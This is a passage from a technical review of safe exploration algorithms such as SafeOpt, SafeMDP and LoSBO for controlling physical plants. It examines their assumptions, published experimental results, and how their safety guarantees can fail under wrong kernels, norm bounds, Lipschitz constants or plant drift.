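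The proof assumes a bounded norm, a valid Lipschitz constant, and an initial safe set in which every state can reach every other. It also requires that the certified set never shrink, which SafeMDP ensures by intersecting its intervals as SafeOpt does. The most demanding assumption for a plant is that $f$ is known and deterministic. Every action must have one result, and SafeMDP must be given that result in advance because it learns only which states are safe.

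A vehicle moving between the squares of a map comes close to this assumption. Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover, using real terrain data from Mars. The map covered 120 by 70 metres, divided into one-metre squares. The rover could climb slopes of at most 30 degrees, and the researchers set the safety limit at 25 degrees. Driving downhill was allowed, so the rover could enter a crater in one corner by a series of safe moves and then be unable to climb out.

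SafeMDP explored more than 80 percent of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds and stayed out of the crater. A version without the return condition soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. A version that checked for a way back but not for slope crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe move, as did random exploration. When the researchers left out expanders and measured wherever the model was most uncertain, the rover stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

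The comparison shows that neither the slope limit nor the return condition was enough by itself. It is weaker evidence for the theorem because the researchers tuned the model to this terrain and used intervals of only 1.4 standard deviations. They also used only the latest interval, so a state could lose its certificate in the experiment.

The computing time for Gaussian processes grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, keep SafeMDP's three conditions but estimate the safety function with a weighted average of nearby measurements. The algorithm stores a few running totals for each state. A new measurement changes the totals only for states within a fixed distance $\lambda$, so update time does not grow with the number of measurements. The error bound includes a term $L\lambda$,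 the most that the safety function can change over that distance, which more data cannot reduce. The method needs a Lipschitz constant but no norm bound, and like SafeMDP it intersects its intervals so that the certified set cannot shrink.

On a Martian grid of 40 by 40 squares, Murali and colleagues' method took 0.79 seconds to explore and caused no violations, while a method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and caused one. They also report nearly three times as many certified states, but this comparison is hard to interpret because their count of 1,979 exceeds the 1,600 squares in the grid they describe. They reused the Lipschitz constant from an artificial test, and the guarantee covers the Martian slopes only if that value is valid there. Their method needs less computation but more measurements than the Gaussian process method, so it suits a rover with a weak processor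 but not a plant where each measurement takes an hour.

### When an action can have several results

A rover can skid, and a valve can stick. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, replace SafeMDP's deterministic transitions with random ones whose probabilities are known. A state now passes one step of the return test if some action has a chance of leading into $S$ and no chance of leading out of $P$:

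$$r(P,S) = S \cup \{x \in P : \Pr(x' \in S) > 0 \text{ and } \Pr(x' \in P) = 1 \text{ for some action } u\},$$

where $x'$ is the random next state. After repeating this step until nothing more joins, the algorithm puts the result in place of $P$ and starts again, until nothing more drops out.

The repetition matters because a bad outcome may be a safe state with no way back. Suppose that in the five-state reactor the feed valve sometimes sticks, so that the action at B leads to C with probability 0.9 and to D with probability 0.1. B passes the first time because C and D are both within the temperature limit, but D fails, as before. In the second pass D is no longer an allowed destination, so B fails too. C still has a way back, but the reactor can only get to C through B, so the sticking valve reduces the certified set from three states to one.

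Shinde and colleagues ran 80 trials with a simulated ground robot that had to reach a goal among hazards such as craters. The robot moved as intended with probability 0.35 and otherwise slid off diagonally. Their method reached the goal every time without a violation. A version of GoOSE, which assumes deterministic transitions, broke the safety limit in 65 percent of trials, even though the researchers let it check each next step and replan. Eighty trials without a violation are consistent with a true failure rate of almost 4 percent.

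Computing these sets is impractical when states are continuous, so the continuous version drops the return condition and checks only that the likely results of each move are safe. In 425 runs of each method, it broke the limit 6.8 percent of the time, against 49.8 percent for the comparison method. The researchers attribute its failures mainly to poorly chosen Gaussian process parameters.

They then applied this version to a simulated robot arm that had to push past containers of unknown weight without tipping them too far. In 55 trials, the arm tipped a container past the limit in at most 3.6 percent of cases, against 50.9 percent for the deterministic version. With several containers, the safe set consists of the positions that are safe with respect to all of them. This set can shrink when a container moves, and the researchers acknowledge that the guarantee of a safe return is then lost.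 In this case, the arm's own pushing has removed states that the way back depended on, even though the containers' weights and the table have not changed.

### Certifying a region from which a controller recovers

On most plants nobody knows $f$ exactly, so the algorithm also has to learn the dynamics. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) does this by certifying a controller together with its *region of attraction*, the states from which that controller brings the plant back to a target state. The algorithm then doesn't have to find a path back, because the controller already running provides it.

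Their certificate uses a *Lyapunov function* $V(x)$, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. If the controller $\pi$ lowers $V$ at every step from every state where $V(x) \le c$, the plant cannot leave that region and moves towards the target. Since the dynamics are uncertain, the condition must hold for every model in $\mathcal{F}_n$, the set of dynamics that agree with the confidence intervals after $n$ measurements:

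$$V\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) < V(x) \quad \text{for all } f \in \mathcal{F}_n \text{ and all } x \text{ with } V(x) \le c,$$

except for states close to the target, which the initial controller already covers. The largest $c$ that passes gives the certified region. The algorithm checks the condition on a grid and uses Lipschitz constants to cover the states in between.

In a hypothetical case, the state is a temperature's deviation from its target, and the model predicts that the controller halves the deviation at each step. The algorithm has data for deviations of up to 4 °C, where the prediction may be wrong by up to 1 °C. Beyond that, the possible error grows by 1 °C per degree. From a deviation of 5 °C, the next deviation is at most 2.5 + 2 = 4.5 °C, so the plant is recovering. From 6 °C, it could be 3 + 3 = 6 °C, so recovery is no longer guaranteed and the certified region ends there. Once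 the algorithm has collected data for deviations of up to 6 °C, the same calculation extends the region to 10 °C. Within 2 °C of the target, the deviation may not shrink at each step, but it cannot rise above 2 °C again.

The engineer must supply an approximate model, a norm bound, Lipschitz constants, a Lyapunov function, and an initial controller that is stable in some small region. The algorithm then takes measurements where the dynamics are most uncertain inside the certified region and adjusts the controller to enlarge that region. As in SafeMDP, intersecting the intervals keeps existing certificates valid. In simulation, Berkenkamp and colleagues improved a neural network controller for an inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall.

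Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, adapted this approach to industrial processes. Engineers often have a linear model that is accurate near one operating point, and the method needs little more than that. It writes the dynamics as $\dot{x} = Ax + Bu + r(x)$, where $A$ and $B$ come from the linear model, and learns the remainder $r$ with a Gaussian process. A state passes if some permitted action $u$ satisfies

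$$\nabla V(x)^{\top}\big(Ax + Bu + \mu_n(x)\big) + b_n\,\sigma_n(x)\,\|\nabla V(x)\| + \lambda V(x) \le 0.$$

The first term is the predicted rate of change of $V$. The second allows for the largest plausible error in that prediction, where $b_n$ multiplies the standard deviation, and the third sets a minimum rate of decrease. Looking only one step ahead keeps the calculation small enough for a real-time controller. The certified set usually expands as $\sigma_n$ falls, but the method recomputes it from the latest model, and the definition does not prevent it from shrinking.

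If no action passes the test, the controller takes the action that comes closest to passing, and the certificate no longer applies. A falling $V$ also keeps the plant only within a region of the form $V(x) \le c$, so states that pass are secure only if they lie in such a region where every state passes and respects the limits.

The intervals were often too narrow. Tonini and colleagues compared several kernels trained on the same data from a simulated system with two state variables. Smooth squared exponential kernels predicted the remainder well on average, but their nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value only about 34 percent of the time. A rougher kernel predicted less accurately, but its intervals contained the true value 74.5 percent of the time. They propose widening the intervals by a factor estimated from data held back from training. Without some such correction, a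 controller using the smooth kernels would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty at many states.

### Plans that always have a safe ending

A region of attraction is specific to one controller, and a plant may have good operating states outside it. *Model predictive control* offers more freedom. At each step, the controller plans several actions ahead, carries out the first and plans again. In *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018) require every plan to end in a *terminal set*, a region where a known fallback controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely. They also require the whole plan to stay within the limits for all dynamics that are plausible under the model.

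This rule keeps a safe ending available at every step. If the controller cannot find a new plan, it carries out the rest of the previous one, which still leads to the terminal set, where the fallback controller takes over. The method therefore certifies a plan from the current state rather than a fixed set of states. The engineer has to know the terminal set, the fallback controller, an approximate model and a norm bound. The terminal set can stay the same size. As the model improves, the range of states that a plan might pass through narrows, so plans can go further from the terminal set and still be guaranteed to return.

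The uncertainty accumulates with each planned step, and Tonini and colleagues object that this can make long plans too cautious. Koller and colleagues guarantee safety but not learning, so a controller could stay safe forever without learning enough to improve.

In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) proved a guarantee for both. This is difficult because a controller with an uncertain model cannot reliably steer the plant to the state where a measurement is needed. Their algorithm, SageDynX, chooses a plan that is safe under all plausible dynamics and, under at least one of them, passes through a state where the model is very uncertain. If the plant reaches that state, the measurement is informative. Otherwise, the model was wrong somewhere along the way, and the data from that part of the path are informative instead.

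With high probability, the plant respects its limits at all times. After a finite number of rounds, the algorithm also has a plan for a fixed number of steps ahead that is nearly as good as the best one it could have found by safe exploration. Between measurements, SageDynX only has to keep a way back available. It does not have to restart from a fixed state or return to the terminal set, which suits a plant that runs continuously.

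These guarantees rest on strong assumptions about the terminal set, which may grow but must never shrink. The fallback controller must hold the plant there under all plausible dynamics, and the controller must be able to steer from any state in the set to any other within a fixed time. The performance result requires the dynamics inside the set to be known already to within a tolerance. The bound on learning time can grow exponentially with the length of the plan if the plant amplifies small differences between states.

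Prajapat and colleagues tested SageDynX in simulations of a drone with unknown aerodynamic effects and of a racing car. They compared it with two alternatives, one that never learned and one that explored for 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before pursuing the task. Averaged over ten runs, SageDynX's total shortfall relative to a controller that knew the dynamics exactly was about a tenth of that of either alternative. Computing a plan for the car took about 32 milliseconds, fast enough for real-time control.

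Checking a plan against all plausible dynamics is expensive, and a cheaper option is to check a finite sample of them. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, draw $M$ random models from the Gaussian process and accept a controller only if it satisfies a tightened limit in all of them. At least one sample is close to the true dynamics, with probability $1-\delta$, if

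$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\left(1 - e^{-d\left(B^2/2 + \phi\right)}\right)},$$

where $d$ is the number of state variables, $B$ is the norm bound, and $\phi$ increases with the accuracy required. For $B = 2$, $\phi = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, two state variables need about 1,200 samples and four need about 490,000. The researchers report that far fewer are enough in practice, but the theorem does not cover those smaller numbers.

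Their guarantee is also weaker, because it limits the *expected* total cost of a run and does not certify individual states. If crossing a limit costs 1 and the permitted expected cost is 0.1, one run in ten may cross it. That may be acceptable for a limit on gripper wear but not for one on reactor pressure.

### How large the certified set can become

As an algorithm certifies more states, it can collect data that improves its model, which lets it certify still more. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) proved where this process stops. Their *uncertain model* lists all the next states that are still possible for each state and action. A *feasible zone* is a set of state–action pairs whose states all satisfy the limits and whose possible next states all belong to the zone. The plant can then stay safe indefinitely,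 but it may be unable to return to where it began. The researchers assume instead that each run can start from any chosen state.

Their algorithm alternates between finding the largest feasible zone under the current model and exploring that zone fully, removing every next state that the data rule out. Some of these removals apply to states outside the zone, because the dynamics cannot change faster than their Lipschitz constant allows. Yang and colleagues show that without some such continuity assumption, data from inside the zone could never enlarge it.

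In this framework, the zone's growth can be proved and doesn't have to be imposed as a requirement. Updates to the model only remove possibilities, so a zone that was feasible under the old model remains feasible under the new one. With finitely many states and actions, the process must reach an *equilibrium*, where the zone is the largest the model permits and the model is as precise as data from the zone can make it. This zone may still be smaller than the one an engineer with perfect knowledge would choose.

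Finding every removable possibility is computationally intractable in general, so the practical version removes only those that fail a simpler test. The researchers tried it on small simulated systems with deterministic dynamics and coarse grids. For a point whose acceleration the controller sets, the zone reached 100 percent of the theoretical maximum in eight rounds. For a pendulum, it stopped at about 52 percent after 14 rounds. Either the pendulum's true equilibrium is smaller than the maximum, or the simpler test missed some possibilities that could have been removed.

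The first system was extremely sensitive to the Lipschitz constant, whose true value is 1.73. With 1.90, the zone still reached 100 percent of the maximum, but took ten rounds. With 2.00, an overestimate of only 16 percent, exploration stopped after two rounds at about 1 percent. Halving the radius of the small region around the target where the dynamics were known exactly at the start also hurt exploration, and the zone reached less than half a percent. The coarse grid may explain part of these sudden drops, as it can with SafeOpt.

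Yang and colleagues advise starting with an overestimate and lowering it until the zone reaches a useful size, without going below the true value. On a real plant nobody knows the true value, so an engineer following this advice cannot be sure when to stop lowering the estimate.

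## How the guarantee can fail although nothing changes

If an engineer lowers the Lipschitz constant too far, the certificates are wrong from the start. If the plant then crosses a limit at a certified setting, the violation looks the same as one caused by months of wear. Discarding old readings helps if the plant has changed, but if the constant is wrong, new readings will lead to the same error.

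SafeOpt's safety guarantee depends on five conditions unrelated to time. They concern the kernel, the norm bound $B$, the noise, the Lipschitz constant $L$ and the initial safe set. Engineers can check some of these against data much better than others.

### A kernel that does not fit

The confidence intervals are valid only if the safety function belongs to the kernel's family of functions, its RKHS. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan et al., 2025) regards this as a mild assumption because many kernels can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn et al., 2024) points out that the function itself must be in the family, not just close to a member of it. Even the right type of kernel can exclude the function if the lengthscale is wrong, and then no value of $B$ is high enough.

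The dangerous error is setting the lengthscale too long. When Fiedler and colleagues made it four times too long, roughly a tenth of SafeOpt's runs broke the safety limit. They report 12.57 percent for all runs and 9.43 percent for the worst function, but these figures are inconsistent because the overall rate cannot exceed the worst function's rate. A lengthscale five times too short led to poorer final settings. Choosing a smoother kernel than the true one made almost no difference to performance as long as the lengthscale was right.

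In principle, engineers can detect a wrong kernel from data. They would take noise-free measurements at more and more closely spaced settings, each time computing the smallest norm of any function in the family that passes through all the readings. This norm levels off if the safety function belongs to the family and grows without limit if it doesn't. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) consider this growth easy to detect.

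It is much harder on a running plant, where readings are few and noisy and come only from certified settings. The function may be most irregular just outside those settings. Tokmak and colleagues give the example of a system that multiplies its deviation from the target by a constant at every step. The deviation dies out if the constant is 0.9999 but grows exponentially if it is 1.0001, so performance collapses at the edge of the safe range.

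### A norm bound that is too low

The same calculation gives a minimum for the norm but never a maximum. In the reactor example, a noise-free margin of 1.5 bar at 150 °C means the norm is at least 1.5. A second margin of 0.5 bar at 153 °C would raise the minimum to 2.6. An engineer who had assumed a bound of 2 would then know it was too low. But no finite number of readings can show that 3 is high enough, because the function may still behave irregularly between them.

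Most implementations use constant widths, which don't require a norm bound, for a practical reason. After the single trial at 150 °C, the model can certify 153 °C only if the multiplier is below about 3.3. The theoretical multiplier is always larger than the norm bound $B$, so with it the model cannot certify 153 °C if $B$ is about 3.3 or more.

Fiedler and colleagues argue that the proof does not hold when the confidence interval's width is a constant multiple of the standard deviation. Two standard deviations give the usual 95 percent interval, but that percentage applies to one setting at one time, for a function drawn at random from the model, not to a whole campaign on one fixed function.

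The researchers first tested how often intervals of width 2 miss the function. For each of 100 random functions with a norm of 10, they generated 10,000 sets of 100 noisy readings. On average, the function left its interval at one or more points in 27 percent of the sets, but this rate varied greatly between functions. The test was demanding because the readings came from only a quarter of the range over which they checked the intervals.

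An interval that misses the true value does harm only if the algorithm acts on it, so the experiments also included 10,000 runs of SafeOpt itself on one function. With a width of 2, SafeOpt tried an unsafe setting in 2,862 of them. That function was the worst of 100, and the average across all 100 was about 4 percent of runs.

Their corrected algorithm, Real-β-SafeOpt, uses a width for which a proof exists:

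$$\sqrt{\beta_n} = B + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\left(I + \frac{K_n}{\lambda}\right) + 2\ln\frac{1}{\delta}},$$

where $\eta$ bounds the spread of the noise and $\lambda$ is the noise variance entered in the model. The determinant depends only on the settings tried so far, so a computer can evaluate it directly. It replaces the information term in the earlier formula, which is harder to calculate and usually makes the intervals wider than necessary. The engineer still has to supply $B$. The table compares the constant width with three values of $B$, of which 10 is correct.

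| Interval width | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| From $B = 2.5$ | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
| From $B = 10$ | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| From $B = 20$ | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |

Final performance is measured on a scale from the safety threshold (0 percent) to the true optimum (100 percent). The correct bound removed all violations, but almost a third of the runs never started exploring. With a bound twice as high, more than two thirds never did. Choosing a very high bound to be safe therefore doesn't solve the problem, and nobody can tell which bounds are very high without knowing the function.

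### Estimating the norm from data

Several researchers have tried to calculate the bound instead of guessing it. *PACSBO* (2024) was an early safe optimization algorithm that did this. Tokmak and colleagues' 2025 method draws 1,000 random functions from the kernel's family, all of which fit the readings so far. It computes their norms, discards some of the largest, and uses the largest remaining norm as the bound. As readings accumulate, the random functions become more alike and the bound gets tighter.

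The estimate was too low for two of 200 test functions. On another function, with a norm of 5, ordinary SafeOpt broke the safety limit when its bound on the norm was 1, and failed to find the optimum in the available trials when the bound was 25. The new method stayed safe and found the optimum. The researchers also tuned a real Furuta pendulum in 30 trials without a violation.

They also proved a safety guarantee, but with the values used in their experiments, it ensures a safe campaign with a probability of only about 89 percent. The guarantee also assumes that the true function's norm is like another draw from the distribution of the random functions' norms. They acknowledge that this amounts to a prior belief about the unknown function. Instead of guessing one number, the engineer has to trust that the random functions are typical of the plant.

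Wenzel and colleagues estimate the norm without such a population of functions. They measure on finer and finer grids, fit a curve to the growth of the computed norm, and extrapolate to a grid spacing of zero. The measurements must be noise-free and safe to take everywhere, and the function must be somewhat smoother than the kernel requires. The method also does not work with the squared exponential kernel. It can work when the unknown function is the output of a slow computer program, but it cannot supply $B$ for a plant whose safe settings are not yet known.

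### Noise with large or uneven errors

The usual proofs assume that large measurement errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution and the noise has the same spread at every setting. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, name network delays, radar readings, and machines whose noise depends on the setting being tuned as cases where these assumptions can fail. A reading that is far too high makes the safety margin look larger than it is, and the algorithm may then certify unsafe settings nearby.

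In one method, the engineer supplies a noise distribution that a computer can sample. The algorithm takes the largest error among these samples as a bound on the noise in a trial and widens its intervals accordingly. This covers rare large errors and noise that varies between settings, if the distribution is right. The method still needs the function's norm.

Noise is easier to check than the norm, because repeated readings at one certified setting show how much they scatter. But 100 repeats will miss an error that occurs once in 1,000 readings about nine times out of ten. The scatter at one setting also doesn't show how noisy an untried setting will be.

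### A Lipschitz constant that is too low

If $L$ is set too low, the algorithm can certify unsafe settings, as on the invented machine with $L = 0.5$. Two readings give a lower bound on $L$, just as they do for the norm, but no number of readings gives an upper bound. Fiedler and colleagues reject existing methods of estimating $L$ for this purpose because they require measurements at settings that must already be safe. Still, $L$ is easier for engineers to understand than an RKHS norm, for which hardly anyone has an intuition. Engineers may know, for example, roughly how many bar of margin a reactor can lose per degree.

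Fiedler and colleagues therefore proposed Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization, or LoSBO, which certifies settings without using the Gaussian process. If the last trial at setting $a_{n-1}$ gave the reading $y$, and the noise never exceeds $E$, the new certified set is

$$S_n = S_{n-1} \cup \left\{a : y - E - L\,\|a - a_{n-1}\| \ge 0\right\}.$$

This is SafeOpt's certification rule, but it uses $y - E$, the smallest margin consistent with the reading, instead of the lower end of a confidence interval. In the reactor, a reading of 1.5 bar with $E = 0.2$ bar and $L = 0.2$ bar per degree certifies every temperature within 6.5 degrees of the one measured.

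This guarantee holds with certainty, not just with high probability, as long as $L$ and $E$ are valid. The Gaussian process is used only to pick which certified setting to try next, so a wrong kernel or interval width may waste trials but cannot cause an unsafe one.

On the same 100 functions, LoSBO caused no violations and reached a final performance of 90.9 percent, better than SafeOpt with the correct norm. But the researchers calculated $L$ from the true functions and added 10 percent, so the tests do not show whether an engineer could have found a valid $L$. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore everything it could safely reach.

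In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) argue that as long as safety depends on a norm bound, nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice. They suggest deriving $L$ from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge in each case whether the value is reliable.

Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control*, did this for the steering controller of a self-driving Opel Astra. They extended LoSBO to several safety functions and set the Lipschitz constants from simulations and expert knowledge. The car had to stay within two metres of its planned path and avoid turning too sharply after a simulated disturbance. It met both limits in 15 trials with one parameter and 13 trials with three. Tracking improved by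 70 percent in the first case and 28 percent in the second.

A communication fault corrupted some readings during these trials. The car stayed safe, but such an error can exceed any noise bound based on the sensors, and the guarantee would not cover it.

### An initial safe set that is not safe

Newer algorithms still need a safe starting point. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026), for example, requires at least one setting known to be safe.

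If the initial setting is in fact unsafe, measuring it will usually reveal the error, but only by running the plant there. Even then, the algorithm may not act on the result, because SafeOpt keeps the initial settings in its certified set whatever the readings are. Engineers therefore need to check the first readings themselves. If the plant has run at the initial setting for years, the safety of that setting is probably the best supported of the five conditions, but a setting that comes only from a simulation deserves more suspicion.

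### Cautious behaviour without a guarantee

Constant widths have often worked well on real machines, including the quadrotor and the Furuta pendulum. In Menn and colleagues' simulations of the car, a version of SafeOpt for several safety functions caused no violations with one, two or three parameters, in 100 runs of each. The theoretical width has to cover the worst-case function that the norm bound allows, and many real safety functions are probably much better behaved. Fiedler and colleagues accept that such algorithms have been useful, but say they deliver "cautious" behaviour rather than a hard guarantee.

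Safety violations have also occurred in practice. Stenger and colleagues, whose review covers 110 studies on real hardware, cite Wischnewski, Betz and Lohmann's 2019 trials on an autonomous racing car, where wrong model parameters led to violations. Menn and colleagues mention two projects from 2021 that refitted the model's parameters during tuning and also had violations. Many users of safe optimization now fix these parameters beforehand. That prevents a bad refit, but Stenger and colleagues note that it is not always clear how to choose the values for an unknown function.

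A small and unknown chance of crossing a limit may be acceptable for a drone in a net or an accelerator with an automatic shutdown, but not for a reactor that could run away. Trying out widths on the plant until the violations stop doesn't help there, because the search itself involves the violations that the guarantee is supposed to prevent.

### Repeating an old measurement

SafeOpt's confidence intervals can show that at least one of its assumptions is false. If the latest interval at a setting does not overlap the earlier ones, no fixed value of the safety function fits them all. The false assumption could be any of the five conditions, or the assumption that the plant has not changed.

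To tell the two kinds of failure apart, engineers can remeasure an earlier setting. The setting should have a wide safety margin, in case the plant has changed and made it less safe. If nothing has changed and the noise never exceeds $E$, the two readings differ by at most $2E$, because each is within $E$ of the same true value.

Suppose the reactor crosses its pressure limit at 156 °C, a temperature certified as safe. The first reading at 150 °C was 1.5 bar, and $E$ is 0.2 bar. If a new reading at 150 °C is 1.4 bar, the old result still holds, and the more likely explanation is that the Lipschitz constant was too low or the lengthscale was too long. If the new reading is 0.8 bar, either the plant has changed or the noise bound is wrong. A few more readings at 150 °C can usually show which, because noise scatters the readings around the old value while a lasting change shifts them all.

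Repeating an earlier trial can miss a change that is smaller than the noise or affects only other settings. A worn compressor may reduce the safety margin at high load but not at low load, so the most informative setting to repeat is the one closest to failure that still has a comfortable margin. Feedstock and outside temperature also need to match the first trial, since either can shift the reading even if the equipment hasn't changed.

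## Where the proofs assume that nothing changes

If several new readings at 150 °C agree on 0.8 bar, where the old reading was 1.5, the reactor has changed. SafeOpt's proof then no longer supports any of its certificates, even those for settings that are still safe. The proof assumes a fixed plant in several separate steps, so repairing one does not repair the others.

### Following the safety proof

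Berkenkamp and colleagues prove safety by induction. The initial settings are safe by assumption. Suppose that every setting certified so far is safe too, and that SafeOpt now certifies a new setting $a$ from an old one, $a'$. Then

$$0 \le l_n(a') - L\|a' - a\| \le g(a') - L\|a' - a\| \le g(a).$$

The first inequality is the certification rule. The second holds because the confidence interval contains the true safety function, and the third is the definition of the Lipschitz constant. The chain assumes that the safety function does not change over time. On a changing plant, each trial $t$ has its own safety function $g_t$, and the chain guarantees that the trial is safe only if $l_n(a') \le g_t(a')$.

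The proof first assumes that every reading is the value of one function $g$ plus noise that averages to zero. In a reactor's cooling system, deposits build up on the heat exchanger (fouling), so the same temperature setting leaves a smaller pressure margin each week. The older readings are therefore all higher than the margins those settings would give now. The model can only treat this error as noise, but the error doesn't average out as readings accumulate because it is always in the same direction.

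SafeOpt also intersects each new interval with the earlier ones, so the lower end never falls. Suppose the interval at some setting runs from 0.4 to 1.3 bar, and compressor wear then cuts the true margin to 0.2 bar. New readings might put the latest interval at 0.1 to 0.3 bar, but the lower end stays at 0.4. With a Lipschitz constant of 0.2 bar per degree, SafeOpt still certifies every temperature within two degrees of that setting. The two intervals no longer overlap, so a program that stores their ends separately would record a lower end of 0.4, an upper end of 0.3 and a width of −0.1 bar. Because SafeOpt favors settings with wide intervals, it would be unlikely to measure this one again, despite the contradiction.

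The induction also assumes that the initial setting stays safe. A plant may have run safely at that setting for years until a more reactive feedstock makes it unsafe, but SafeOpt still keeps it certified. Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, demonstrate this with an artificial problem in which the safe region is a disc that moves back and forth once every 50 steps. According to their formula, the only initial setting is unsafe during 15 of those 50 steps, yet SafeOpt counts it as safe throughout.

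In plants where actions have lasting effects, the algorithm must also preserve a way back to safe states. Turchetta and colleagues prove that SafeMDP can travel safely between any two certified states, but the proof assumes that where each action leads never changes. The return operator keeps previously certified states without retesting them, so a state that once had a way back stays certified permanently.

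In the five-state reactor, stopping the feed in B leads to C and from there back to A. Suppose a maintenance crew replaces the feed valve with one that closes too slowly, so that the same action now leads to D, from which the reactor cannot return. The temperatures in A and B are unchanged, so measuring the safety function there would not detect the change, and the first sign of it would be the reactor's arrival in D.

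Algorithms that learn the dynamics have a similar weakness. The method of Yang and colleagues permanently removes next states that the data have ruled out, and after a change the true next state may be among those removed. SageDynX needs a terminal set that never shrinks and a fallback controller that always works there. If the fallback is a person, returning to safety can become impossible even when the equipment hasn't changed, because operators can become slower at recovering the plant.

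The limit itself may also change. If a safety review lowers the pressure alarm by 0.5 bar, every stored margin becomes 0.5 bar too large, although the reactor behaves as before. This is the easiest change to correct for, since the engineer knows its date and size and can subtract 0.5 bar from the stored margins, recompute the intervals and check the initial settings again. A limit based on performance is harder to update. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' first quadrotor test, the limit was a fixed multiple of the initial controller's cost, and a heavier load would change that cost. Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023), in *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, therefore allow the threshold to differ between operating modes.

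LoSBO does without the statistical model but has the same problem. It adds newly certified settings to the old set and never removes any, so its guarantee, which is certain on a fixed plant, can fail on a changing one. The Lipschitz constant can also become outdated, for instance if a worn valve makes the margin fall by 0.3 bar per degree instead of 0.2.

The near-optimality half of SafeOpt's theorem also fails, because it guarantees that the best setting found will remain nearly optimal in all later rounds. Theorists who study performance on drifting functions aim for a weaker guarantee. Mandl and Kekkonen (2026), in *Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration*, explain that if the function keeps changing, the average shortfall from the best setting generally cannot shrink to zero, so they bound it in terms of the drift rate. For the squared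 exponential kernel, their bound grows roughly with the fourth root of that rate, so halving the bound requires drift about 16 times slower.

### Why more data can make matters worse

Suppose the reactor runs repeatedly at one setting. The prior variance is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation $\eta$ of 0.1 bar. After $n$ measurements there, the model's standard deviation is

$$\sigma_n = \sqrt{\frac{\eta^2}{n + \eta^2}} \approx \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{n}},$$

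which is about 0.01 bar for $n = 100$. Now let the true margin fall by $d = 0.001$ bar per measurement, a hundredth of the noise. The prediction is practically the average of all the readings, so at the next trial it is too high by about

$$\frac{d\,(n+1)}{2}.$$

After 100 measurements this lag is 0.05 bar, or five standard deviations.

| Measurements | Standard deviation (bar) | Lag (bar) | Lag in standard deviations |
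|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.006 | 0.2 |
| 25 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.7 |
| 50 | 0.014 | 0.026 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.051 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 0.007 | 0.101 | 14.2 |

With intervals of two standard deviations, the true margin is typically below the interval's lower end from about the 54th measurement onwards. A wider interval only delays this, because the ratio in the last column grows in proportion to $n^{1.5}$, while the multiplier from the theorem hardly grows. For a norm bound of 2, a failure probability of 5 percent and 100 measurements at this one setting, the theorem gives a multiplier of about 3.2, which is already too small.

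The prediction itself also gets worse after a while. Its typical error is smallest, at 0.024 bar from noise and lag combined, when it averages about 27 readings. With 100 readings the error is 0.051 bar, slightly more than if it averaged only the last four.

An engineer could find this drift in the same data by fitting a straight line to the 100 readings in the order they were taken. The line would typically show a decline of nearly three standard errors. The Gaussian process cannot use that evidence, because its formulas give the same result for any order of the readings. Refitting the noise level does not help either, because most of the scatter is noise and the drift would raise the estimate only from 0.100 to about 0.104 bar.

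SafeOpt's way of choosing trials adds to the problem. A setting with 100 measurements has one of the narrowest intervals, so the algorithm is unlikely to check it again. Mandl and Kekkonen avoid this by discounting older readings, so uncertainty can grow again at a setting that nobody has measured for some time. In their analysis, this discounting prevents an algorithm from becoming permanently overconfident at one point.

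Many practical versions of SafeOpt skip the intersection, so they can withdraw a certificate, but they still weight old readings as heavily as new ones. Suppose the margin starts at 0.5 bar and falls by 0.001 bar per trial while the plant keeps running at this setting. The setting becomes unsafe after 500 trials. The average of the readings falls half as fast as the margin, so with intervals of two standard deviations, a practical version would typically withdraw the certificate after about 986 trials, about 486 of them past the limit. With the intersection, the lower end of the interval would settle at roughly 0.45 bar and the certificate would never lapse.

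### Drifts, switches and cycles

How quickly old data become misleading depends on the kind of change. In a slow drift, such as fouling or wear, a reading is nearly right when taken and grows less accurate with age. *Data Driven Drift Correction For Complex Optical Systems* (2025) deals with a machine that drifts in this way, along with its operating conditions, and uses a method that relies on a sliding window of recent measurements.

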